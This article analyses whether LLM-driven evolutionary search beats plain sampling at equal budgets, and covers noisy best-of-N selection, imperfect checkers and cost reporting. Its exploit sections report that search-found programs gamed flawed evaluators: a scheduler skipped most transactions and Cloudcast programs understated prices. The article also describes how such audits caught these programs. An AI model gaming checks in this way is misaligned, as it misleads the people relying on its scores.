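The loop picks the three programs for the prompt without using their scores, so a poor program is as likely to be included as a good one. It has three settings of its own, while ShinkaEvolve, the main method it is compared with in these tests, has dozens.

### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

The first test used nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, in which the goal is a program that makes some quantity as large or as small as possible. Every method had a budget of $20 per problem, the same short prompt and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. The baselines used only the Pro model, while ShinkaEvolve could also call two cheaper ones. The team adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings in its favour because the defaults were not competitive.

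| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Plain sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation (low) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation (high) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (low) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (low) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (high) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
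| Distance ratio (low) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles (high) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number (high) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing (high) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across the nine problems, plain sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Conditioned sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Two equally good methods would split seven untied problems at least as unevenly as 2–5 about 45% of the time. The results are therefore consistent with no difference between the methods, but they can't rule out a fairly large one.

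The baselines took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because independent samples can be generated in parallel.

ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem because running all three methods once cost more than $70. The team sampled extra programs from the baselines to estimate how often each would match ShinkaEvolve at any budget up to $20. Both baselines did well across that range. But the estimate assumes that ShinkaEvolve's single score reflects its true level, so one unlucky run would make the baselines look better than they are.

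The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 to 593, while none of the three $20 methods got past 438. Google DeepMind has not disclosed AlphaEvolve's budget, which Gideoni and colleagues believe was much larger, and AlphaEvolve also had more expert knowledge to work from. The gap could come from the budget, the expert knowledge or the search method. The result still shows that three cheap methods can score about the same while all falling far short of what is possible.

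### A day of machine learning and fifty programs

The second test used ten machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, with 24 hours and one graphics processor for each. It compared the baselines with AIDE, a search system built for such competitions. First drafts of the programs almost never ran without errors, so in both baselines the team had the model repair each program until it worked.

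Conditioned sampling beat AIDE in six of the ten competitions, while plain sampling beat it in two. Conditioned sampling and AIDE each reached the human entrants' median score in eight competitions, and plain sampling reached it in four. A little memory therefore helped here, and the repair step is itself a form of memory.

In the third test, by contrast, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten tasks, which came from ALE-Bench, a benchmark for writing heuristics for hard optimisation problems. Each method could generate 50 programs.

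The limit of fifty programs suits the baselines. ShinkaEvolve often edits part of a file instead of writing a whole program, and in the mathematical test it needed a warm-up period before it became competitive. Fifty programs may be too few for it to recover from a slow start. The cost of fifty programs may also differ between methods. Two equally good methods would split ten tasks 8–2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so neither of these results is conclusive alone.

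### Hints, formulations and time limits

A comparison at equal spending can still be unfair if one method gets more help. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, such as using circles of different sizes, placing some in the corners and calling a numerical optimiser. All three runs with these hints reached the best known bound, compared with one of three runs with a minimal prompt. Six runs are weak evidence, because a split this favourable to the hints would occur 20% of the time even if they had no effect.

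The same hints did not help the baselines. Plain sampling reached 2.626 with the hints and 2.632 without them, while conditioned sampling reached 2.621 with them and 2.6359 without. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tends to make. Plain sampling did benefit from a function that calculates the best radii exactly, which let it find the same packing as ShinkaEvolve within 1,000 samples. Giving every method the same prompt can therefore favor one of them, so it's safer to test each method with and without the hints.

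The formulation of a problem can matter even more. For the uncertainty inequality, programs look for the best function within a family built from a few standard polynomials. AlphaEvolve and all three $20 methods lowered the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni's team then rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight terms instead of four. With this new formulation, all three methods reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about twenty times as large as the earlier one.

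Narrowing the family by capping each circle's radius at 0.1 had the opposite effect, and all three methods stopped at 2.514. Scores from papers that use different formulations are therefore weak evidence of which search was better.

The time limit for each candidate program is easy to overlook, but *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) reports a particularly large improvement when that limit was raised from 5 to 20 seconds.

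### Two studies in which search wins

Evolution has a clearer advantage in an experiment on mobile networks. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write programs that divide a network's capacity between services. Four services had guaranteed speeds, but the network could never meet all four at once, so the program had to choose which to meet as signals faded and recovered.

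Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Plain sampling used all 64 on fresh programs. Evolution started with 16 fresh programs and then made twelve rounds of four revisions. Each revision prompt contained one of the four best programs, its score and a summary of how it had behaved. The table shows scores on 200 simulations not used in the search.

| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
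| Plain sampling | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Evolution from a crude fixed rule | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Evolution from an expert's rule | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| The expert's rule alone | 0.613 | – |

The first two rows differ by about 2.1 standard errors, so the difference is probably real. If the scores are roughly normal, a single evolutionary run would beat a single sampling run about three-quarters of the time.

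However, the study matched the number of proposals rather than tokens, and a revision prompt is longer than a fresh one. If a revision cost five times as much as a fresh draw, the price of one evolutionary run would cover four sampling runs. Their expected best score would be about $0.158+1.03\times0.160=0.32$, level with evolution. This estimate favors sampling because it assumes that the search scores always identify the best of the four runs. It also fits poorly with the study's own curves, in which sampling gained little after the first draws.

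The crude rule scored about zero by itself, but evolution did much better when it started from that rule. Some of the gain may come from extra information, because the rule contained a formula relating signal quality to speed that wasn't in the prompt. Giving plain sampling the same rule would have settled the question, but the study didn't do this.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) compares search methods at equal token budgets. It tests twelve simple search loops, which combine four ways of asking for a new candidate with three ways of choosing earlier ones. The baseline is parallel prompting, in which the model repeatedly revises the same starting solution without seeing its other revisions. Budgets ranged from 150,000 to 2 million tokens across the five tasks.

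On every task, several of the twelve loops beat parallel prompting, but different loops won on different tasks. Parallel prompting usually lost on a route-planning problem but usually won on circle packing.

Comparing the best of twelve loops with the best of only two versions of parallel prompting unfairly favors the loops. If all fourteen were equally good, a loop would still come first on a given task 86% of the time, and loops (not necessarily the same one) would come first on all five tasks 46% of the time. The budgets were also small, with 200,000 tokens for circle packing, compared with tens of millions in IBM's sampling curves. The study establishes that a team can't pick the right loop in advance, and that a badly chosen loop can do worse than no memory.

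### How much memory is enough?

Hill sampling, which Beck and colleagues propose, keeps only the best program so far. In each round, the model writes 64 or 512 separate revisions of it. The best revision replaces that program if it scores at least as high.

The experiment compared hill sampling with repeated revisions of the original program, using the same number of model outputs and three runs per method. Both kinds of prompt contain one program, so equal numbers of outputs should mean roughly equal numbers of tokens. Each problem used a different small open model. Hill sampling clearly won on circle packing. It also did best on the Erdős overlap problem, though repeated revision came fairly close. The methods did not differ significantly on the problem about sums and differences of sets.

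The sets problem shows how a search that builds on earlier work can inherit its mistakes. The supplied program searched only whole numbers below 250, whereas the best known sets contain numbers up to the millions. Every method stopped at 1.1095, the value ShinkaEvolve had reached for $20. In a separate run, Beck's team removed the supplied program, told the model what good sets look like, and changed the model and the time limit. The score rose from 96% to 99% of AlphaEvolve's.

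On the Erdős problem, the team then added the usual search features one at a time, including a memory of several programs, rules that favour variety, separate populations and the output of earlier runs. None significantly improved the score, and most lowered it. The team ran each version three times, so they could have missed a modest benefit.

A much larger test supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested 30 search procedures on three mathematical problems with four models, using more than 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline was essentially hill sampling. They added components to it one at a time to rebuild OpenEvolve and, separately, the search part of TTT-Discover, which explores a tree of programs. They ran every procedure five times for each pair of model and problem, then compared the best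 of the five runs with the best of five baseline runs, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100.

The most successful procedure revised a random earlier program 20% of the time and the best earlier program the rest of the time. In 91% of the comparisons, it beat the baseline on most of the twelve pairs. That result has a p-value of 0.023 on its own, but among 30 procedures, one or two should fall below 0.05 by chance. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.68.

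The full OpenEvolve recipe ranked last and was ahead on most pairs in only 3% of comparisons, but its low rank also wouldn't hold after the same correction. The study supports the view that extra components don't reliably help, but it doesn't establish which procedure is best or worst. Because it did not include plain sampling, it can't show whether keeping one program in memory is better than keeping none.

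### Formal proofs at a few hundred dollars each

The experiments above mostly used small models or small budgets. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Their full agent combined evolutionary search with AlphaProof, a specialised proof system. It solved 9 of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each.

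The team then gave the nine solved problems to a basic agent, which makes independent attempts. Within each attempt, it writes a proof, reads the checker's error messages and tries again. The basic agent solved all nine. The full agent cost between a fifth and half as much as the basic agent on two of the hardest problems, but about twice as much on the rest.

The test problems were ones the full agent had already solved, which favours that agent and makes the basic agent's nine out of nine more impressive. The savings on the two hard problems may come partly from AlphaProof, since adding it to the basic agent improved efficiency on one of them even without evolution. The basic agent is also not plain sampling, because each attempt keeps a record of its own errors, though attempts share no memory.

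### When memory earns its price

A simple model explains much of this pattern. Suppose a good solution needs $m$ separate ideas, and the LLM has probability $q$ of getting each one right in a single attempt. Plain sampling needs all of them in the same program, which takes $1/q^m$ draws on average. A loop that keeps each idea it finds and then looks for the next needs only $m/q$ proposals on average. The table assumes that $q=0.1$ and that a proposal costs six times as much as a draw, roughly the ratio of tokens in IBM's logs.

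| Ideas needed | Draws without memory | Proposals with memory | Cost of those proposals, in draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 180 |

Memory wastes money when a solution needs one idea, roughly breaks even at two, and costs less than a fifth as much as plain sampling at three. A stronger model raises the break-even point. If $q$ is 0.5, a three-idea solution takes plain sampling 8 draws on average, while the proposals used with memory cost as much as 36 draws, and memory doesn't save money until the solution needs seven ideas. This may be why the basic proof agent did so well. Tsoukalas and colleagues say simple loops had performed poorly when they planned the project, and they attribute the improvement partly to better models.

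The model assumes that the evaluator can recognise a partial solution, but a proof checker rejects any unfinished proof. The full proof agent therefore used a cheaper LLM to rank unfinished proofs, which added to its cost. The all-or-nothing path puzzle in the GAMBLe study posed the same problem.

Elaborate search also assumes that partial solutions lead towards good ones, but improving a hand-written circle layout, for example, does not lead to a numerical optimiser. Sakarvadia and colleagues found that candidates in their sequential loops grew more alike, while parallel prompting usually kept more variety. Rejecting candidates that resembled earlier ones made the loops more varied but did not reliably raise their scores. The quality of the first 15 candidates predicted a run's final result better than variety did.

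They therefore used the first part of the budget for parallel prompting, then gave the 15 best results, excluding near-duplicates, to the sequential loop. Averaged over the twelve loops, this beat both parallel prompting alone and the sequential loop alone on all five tasks, with the same total number of tokens. When they gave ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and a third established system only the best early candidate, final scores rose by 2% to 21%.

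Their rule for when to switch ends the parallel stage once the best score has barely improved over a span of 10% or 25% of the budget, depending on the task. They chose these thresholds after looking at the sampling curves for the same tasks, so a new task may not benefit as much.

Gupta and colleagues hedge their choice of procedure in a similar way. They start twelve runs with different procedures and keep the best five after a quarter of the full length, two after half and one after three quarters. This adds up to $(12+5+2+1)/4=5$ full runs. Unlike the attempts at fixing software bugs, these runs have a graded score from the beginning, and by the halfway point that score predicted the final ranking well.

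In replays of recorded runs, this schedule averaged 85.8% of the reference scores, compared with 84.4% for five full runs of the baseline. Nearly nine tenths of that gain came from the Heilbronn problem. Even on that problem, the schedule did worse than the baseline with one of the four models (52% against 56%).

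## How can the best of many runs mislead?

The best score in a search can be too high because the measurement was noisy or because the evaluator accepted something that doesn't solve the problem. Repeating the measurement exposes noise but not a flaw in the evaluator.

### Picking the luckiest candidate

Suppose a search produces fifty programs that would all answer 50% of questions correctly in the long run. A test with about 156 questions measures each program's accuracy with a standard error of 4 points. The best of fifty normally distributed scores lies on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner appears to score

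$$50+2.25\times4=59\%.$$

On a new test, the run with the best score will score 50% on average. The arithmetic is the same as for the expected best of N, but in that case the runs differed in quality. Here all of the spread in scores comes from the test, so none of the gain is real.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased. The same bias inflates the score of a stopping threshold tuned on recorded runs.

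The curse weakens as the options become easier to tell apart. With three equally good options, the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the measurement error. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the average excess falls to 0.54 and the best option wins 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07 and the best option wins 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error had led them to publish 0.22 instead of 0.54, so the curse weakens more slowly than they first thought.

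Their remedy is to pull each estimate towards the average. If true accuracies vary with standard deviation $\tau$ and the measurement error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the best guess for a candidate with score $s$ in a group with mean $m$ is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-m),$$

assuming that both are normally distributed. Suppose the fifty programs have true accuracies that vary by 3 points around 50%, and the error is still 4 points. The winner then appears to score about 61%, but the formula keeps only 9/25 of its lead, which gives 54%. Choosing that program is still the right decision, and only the reported 61% is wrong.

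### Fifty scaffolds and thirty questions

Gideoni and colleagues found the curse in a search for agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a fixed procedure of model calls that turns a question into an answer, for example by asking five times and taking the most common reply. Testing one typically costs $1 to $10, so researchers keep the tests small.

The search used the 30 questions from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, each asked three times, and the final test used the 2025 questions. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, answered them with at most ten calls per question. Plain sampling tested 50 scaffolds, ShinkaEvolve tested about 60, and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents, tested up to 90.

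Every search method's chosen scaffold scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 questions. Hand-written majority votes over five or ten answers dropped by only about 5 points, and that drop probably came from the 2025 questions being harder. On the 2025 questions, both majority votes beat every scaffold the searches had found.

Noise could account for most of the extra loss. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it would take more than 60 passes over the questions to reduce the standard deviation of a measured accuracy to half a percentage point. With three passes, the standard deviation would be about $\sqrt{20}$ times as large, or 2.2 points. The best-scoring of fifty equally good scaffolds would then look about 5 points better than it is. This figure is rough because the estimate comes from a five-answer vote, and other scaffolds may be noisier.

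The team then evaluated the chosen scaffolds ten times each. The scaffolds' accuracy on the same 2024 questions fell for every search method. Plain sampling had looked like the best method after three evaluations, but its lead over ShinkaEvolve was noise. After ten, there was no clear difference between the two, and ShinkaEvolve's scaffold did better in 49% of paired comparisons.

Asking the same 30 questions ten times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't replace a test on 300 different questions. A scaffold that happens to suit those 30 will keep its advantage however often they are asked, and only new questions can reveal that the advantage depends on the original set.

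### Re-testing only the top fifth

Testing every scaffold ten times would be expensive, and most of the money would go on poor ones. Gideoni and colleagues recommend a cheap first test for all candidates and a longer second test for the top 20%. Testing fifty scaffolds three times each, then the best ten another ten times, takes 250 passes instead of the 500 needed to test all fifty ten times.

A simple calculation shows that this saving has only a small downside. Suppose 49 scaffolds are equally good, a 50th is 3 points better, and the noise is as estimated above.

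| Procedure | Passes | Chance of picking the better scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Three passes for all fifty | 150 | 21% |
| Three for all, then ten new ones for the top ten | 250 | 55% |
| Ten passes for all fifty | 500 | 58% |

The staged test does almost as well as the full test at half the price. Most of its failures happen at the first stage, where the better scaffold has a 31% chance of missing the top ten.

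The second stage also inflates the winner's score, though by less. Among ten equally good scaffolds, the one that scored best after ten passes would look nearly 2 points better than it is, so the published score should come from a further test of the winner alone.

### How often one run beats its rivals

An average can also hide how a method usually behaves. In an example from the same paper, one scaffold always scores 20%. Another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise, so its average is higher, at 20.8%. Yet the first scaffold wins 90% of individual comparisons. This share is called the *probability of improvement*, and ties count as half a win.

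For choosing among many scaffolds, Gideoni and colleagues extend it to the *probability of dominance*, the chance that one run of a scaffold beats one run of every rival:

$$P(A_1>A_2,\,A_3,\,\dots,\,A_M).$$

The researchers estimate each scaffold's chance of ranking first by repeatedly drawing one recorded score per scaffold and counting how often each comes first, splitting the credit for ties. Plain sampling with selection by this estimate and staged testing picked a scaffold that beat all those chosen without these two remedies. That scaffold did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers, which needs no search. The researchers applied both remedies together, so their separate effects are unknown.

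When there are many rivals, the measure can favor a scaffold just for being variable. Among fifty scaffolds with the same average, one whose scores vary twice as much as the others' would come first about 14% of the time, against less than 2% for each of the rest, so the rule would choose it. The measure also ignores the size of each win. Someone who will use a scaffold on thousands of questions should care about average accuracy, and so should choose the erratic scaffold in the earlier example.

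### A scheduler that skipped the work

More repetitions would not have helped in the transaction-scheduling task from the two IBM studies. Programs had to order 300 database transactions, split into three workloads of 100, so that the transactions finished as early as possible. The score was $10^6/(1+\text{finishing time})$.

The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice in the submitted order, but not that every transaction appeared. AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. Its finishing time of 46 gave it a score of 21,277. The best complete schedule, from EvoX, took 227 and scored 4,386. Oved and colleagues report that OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap less obviously. It scheduled every transaction in two workloads but dropped about 45 from the third, which raised its score to 4,973.

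In their token study, Oved and colleagues re-ran the winning programs and counted the transactions. Any program that missed a transaction lost its score, including programs from plain sampling. After this audit, the ratio of AdaEvolve's best score to plain sampling's fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, while EvoX's stayed at 1.04. Counting tokens instead of proposals had not exposed the problem, because the search found the exploit early, using few tokens.

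For the audit, the team went through each run in order and re-ran a program only if it would beat the best valid score so far. This meant re-running about six programs per run instead of 200.

Evolution makes such a flaw worse, because a program that skips transactions and scores highly becomes an example in later prompts. Plain sampling can also produce an exploit, but it doesn't carry it into later prompts. In the worst evolutionary run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had its score, so most of the money spent after the exploit first appeared was wasted.

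Two other evaluators, for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, check the output fully, and the audit found no invalid winners among 120 runs of each. On PRISM, the top programs in 22 of 120 runs answered as few as 2% of requests, but an existing check on the success rate had excluded them.

The subtlest flaw was in Cloudcast, whose simulator calculates the cost of a plan from network data that the program itself submits. A plan with understated prices still delivers all the data, so it passes a check for missing data, and it gets the same low cost each time it runs. The team found the flaw only by comparing the submitted network with the real one. One such program had the top score among EvoX's forty runs. If these are the same runs as in the first study, EvoX rose from last place with one run to first with forty because a program understated its prices.

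### Why a larger budget finds more exploits

Two of AdaEvolve's forty scheduling runs found the program that skipped 297 transactions. The group-counting formula for pass@k gives the chance that a smaller set of runs would have included at least one of them:

| Runs | 1 | 3 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one exploit | 5% | 15% | 44% | 76% | 100% |

Extra attempts raise the chance of finding a rare exploit, just as they raise the chance of finding a rare solution. Exploits also have an advantage because legitimate progress slows as programs approach the best possible schedule. An exploit that scores nearly five times as much as any complete schedule will be selected over every legitimate result, even if it appears in only one run.

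Oved and colleagues argue that this strengthens the case for many runs, because one to three runs would rarely have revealed the flaw. That is true if someone reads the winning program, but otherwise forty runs are more likely than one to produce a false result.

Exploits can distort averages too. AdaEvolve also led the scheduling task at a budget of one run, with an average score of 4,766 over 40 runs. If the invalid programs from its two exploiting runs each scored about 21,277, the other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last, behind EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229.

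Whether a search finds an exploit also depends on the model. With gemini-2.5-flash, all 118 winning schedulers that the team re-ran were complete, although three Cloudcast winners misreported their prices. A clean audit with one model is therefore weak evidence that a search with another model will be free of exploits.

### Retrying until a test passes

When the evaluator only accepts or rejects answers, the equivalent of an exploit is a *false positive*, a wrong answer that passes. Even a simple error can pass. One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list, and a model's program also rounded them down to whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

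In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied how such errors affect retrying. The paper partly revises the case for retrying in *AI Agents That Matter*, which all three had helped write. The researchers let models retry until a program passed HumanEval's standard tests, then checked that program with a much larger set of tests.

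Their model of the process has easy and hard tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 58% of tasks were easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per attempt. The other 42% were hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures give the following results:

| Attempts allowed | Correct program accepted (%) | Wrong program accepted (%) | Nothing accepted (%) |
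|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9 | 11.0 | 33.1 |
| 2 | 64.4 | 17.2 | 18.4 |
| 3 | 67.2 | 21.1 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 71.4 | 28.0 | 0.6 |
| Unlimited | 71.6 | 28.4 | 0.0 |

Easy tasks pass almost at once, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where wrong programs are common. As a result, from the third attempt on, a newly accepted program is more likely to be wrong than right. On any single task, though, an accepted program is as likely to be right on the tenth attempt as on the first.

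This model cannot score above 71.6% on any budget, so a stronger model that solves 75% of the tasks at the first attempt would beat it no matter how many retries the weaker model had. Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where several weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of retries. Weaker models also produced more false positives, which further lowered the highest score they could reach.

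The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong program does compared with the benefit of a correct one. If the two are equal, two attempts are best in this example, even when computing is free. If the harm is twice the benefit, one attempt is best, and if it is ten times the benefit, it is better not to try. When a wrong program is no worse than no program, further attempts never hurt. In the experiments, when the harm was four times the benefit, the best number was at most five for all four models tested. When the harm was smaller, the best number was much higher for some models, and the team could not explain why.

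The ceiling depends on the tests as much as on the model. Much of the effect came from tasks with weak tests, and on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct. The ceiling also depends on the loop returning the first program that passes. Using part of the budget for more tests, or to compare several accepted programs, could raise it.

### Paying for a stricter judge

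A judge that gives a graded score offers another way out, because the user can demand a higher score and pay for more attempts. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out what this buys. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an attempt is correct, $T$ the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and $F$ the share of wrong answers it accepts. Retrying until acceptance takes an average of $C$ attempts and gives accuracy $A$, where

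$$C=\frac{1}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F},\qquad A=\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}.$$

If one attempt in five is correct, a lenient setting that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones gives 43% accuracy and takes an average of 2.4 attempts. A strict setting that accepts 50% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones gives 71% accuracy and takes an average of 7.1 attempts.

Making the judge still stricter helps only if it removes a larger share of the remaining wrong answers than of the remaining correct ones. If every stricter setting accepts correct answers at ten times the rate of wrong ones, accuracy stays at 71% regardless of spending. This happens when the judge scores some wrong answers as highly as the best correct ones.

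Dorner and colleagues prove that results at small budgets generally can't predict this ceiling. Accuracy at a small budget reflects how the judge treats weak answers, but at a large budget it depends on how the judge ranks the most convincing ones, so two judges that give identical accuracy at small budgets can differ widely at large ones. Tests of small models on school and competition mathematics agreed with the theory. Even a good forecast of pass@k therefore doesn't predict the accuracy a user will get.

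The paper also compares retrying with drawing a fixed number of answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Under weak assumptions, retrying is more accurate for the same average number of attempts, but the accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit.

An imperfect judge can do more damage when it also guides the search than when it only picks the winner. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* tested searches in which a judge decided which partial solutions to continue. These searches beat repeated sampling when samples were few, but eventually fell behind as the number grew. The paper attributes this to judges misranking partial solutions. Both models tested were small and are now old, so better judges may change the number of samples at which guided search falls behind.

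### Did the true answer pick the winner?

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k runs is correct, which in effect uses the true answer to choose among the runs. A user without that answer can't do this. Suppose each of ten independent runs is correct with probability 0.2, and the user takes the first answer accepted by a checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Pass@10 is about 89%, but the user gets a correct answer only about 66% of the time.

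| Who picks | 10 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (a random run) | 20% | 20% |
| The checker | 66% | 69% |
| The true answer | 89% | Nearly 100% |

All three rows describe the same runs. Ninety more runs raise the true-answer score by 11 points and the user's result by 3. A paper that reports only the last row can make a larger budget look far more useful than it is.

*Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) applies checkers of different strength to candidate programs. The weakest accepts everything, three artificial ones reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and others use a benchmark's public tests, its private tests or both. The full set of tests then determines which programs are correct. This shows whether a method finds better candidates or only benefits from a better checker.

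Using the same tests to select and score programs hides the incorrect ones that pass. If Stroebl and colleagues had scored programs with the standard HumanEval tests they used for selection, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

Using the true answer to pick the best run is legitimate when the user could do the same. Anyone can run the circle-packing checker or a formal proof checker before choosing, so a user can obtain the best of a thousand attempts. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can also pick out the successful attempt. Picking the best run with a benchmark's hidden tests is not legitimate, because users don't have those tests when they choose.

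Where no such check exists, better judging can close part of the gap. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had a model draw many answers at random and then verify them itself in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*. With enough samples and checks, Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed OpenAI's o1-preview on reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies the idea to long agent runs and improves the choice among them with finer scoring scales, repeated judgements and separate criteria.

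These methods don't need the correct answer, but the judging uses tokens too. If checking an answer takes as many tokens as producing it, ten checked answers use as many tokens as twenty unchecked ones. A comparison at equal token budgets then has to give twenty attempts to a rival method that doesn't check its answers.

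## What should a budgeted comparison report?

Readers can catch most of these errors only if they know what each run cost and how it turned out. Few of the sources in the AI Security Institute's survey stated even a cost limit, but some public leaderboards do better.

### What leaderboards publish

In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Their software records every model call with its settings, token counts and cost, and labels it with its task. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 each, and the team published all the logs. The costs are based on token prices from 24 September 2025, and anyone can substitute newer ones.

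For each benchmark, the leaderboard plots accuracy against total cost and draws a *Pareto frontier*, a line through the agents with the best accuracy for their cost. Points on the line between two agents represent splitting the tasks between them. If one agent costs $10 for the whole benchmark and solves 40% of the tasks, and another costs $100 and solves 50%, sending half of the tasks to each would cost about $55 and solve about 45%. An agent that costs $55 and solves 44% is therefore below the line, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more accurate. This works on average over many tasks, but a user with a firm spending limit per task may not be able to afford the expensive agent. The line starts at zero cost and zero accuracy, so a very cheap agent can be on the frontier even if it fails most tasks.

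Higher spending often did little to improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and agent software cost $1,577 and another cost $171, but their accuracy differed by only two points. The frontier also depended on whether the team counted dollars or tokens. Claude Opus 4.1 was on it for one of eight benchmarks when measured in dollars, and for three when measured in tokens.

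In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract says that more reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. If extra reasoning made no difference, slightly more than half of the comparisons would still come out equal or lower. The result therefore shows that more reasoning doesn't reliably improve accuracy, but it doesn't establish that more reasoning reduces it.

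Most scores also come from just one run each, because some benchmarks cost thousands of dollars per model. The leaderboard's set of software bugs has only 50 tasks, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. The reported costs for one coding agent are overstated because they ignore the discount for cached input.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, began reporting cost per task in June. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were then one point apart on its index of overall ability, but cost $1.78 and $0.99 per task, respectively. According to its *Benchmarking Methodology*, the company prices new input, cached input and output separately, weights each benchmark by its share of the index, and divides by the number of tasks.

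By late November, Artificial Analysis' index covered nine evaluations, with one, three or five attempts per task. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* says the company estimates cache discounts from live measurements of each model's typical cache use, not from the test itself. The estimate is closer to a customer's bill but may differ from what the test cost. The formula covers only tokens, and the average doesn't show the large differences between tasks.

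ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists each system's total cost next to its score. In July 2026, for example, the system Tycho scored 100% on the public demonstration games of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark for $2,986. ARC Prize's main list, the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it can't show what a larger budget would achieve.

These leaderboards mostly list one cost and one score for each system, which is not enough for a search loop because its user can choose how many runs to buy.

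### Two methods and $20

Suppose a user has $20 to spend on one problem and can choose between two search loops. The logs contain five runs of method A, at $20 each, and eight runs of method B, at $5 each:

- A scored 60, 62, 64, 66 and 68.
- B scored 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 and 75.

A run of A scores 64 on average and a run of B scores 57.5, so A looks better. But $20 buys four runs of B. Of the 70 possible groups of four, 35 have a best score of 75, 20 have 70, ten have 65, four have 60 and one has 55. The expected best of four is therefore

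$$\frac{35\times75+20\times70+10\times65+4\times60+55}{70}=71.$$

At the user's budget, B leads by 7 points. The same calculation gives the rest of the curve:

| Budget | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | – | 57.5 |
| $10 | – | 65.0 |
| $15 | – | 68.8 |
| $20 | 64 | 71.0 |
| $40 | 66 | 75.0 |
| $60 | 67 | Too few runs |

B's figure at $40 is the highest of its eight scores, so estimating its uncertainty would take more runs. Forty runs of B would cost $200.

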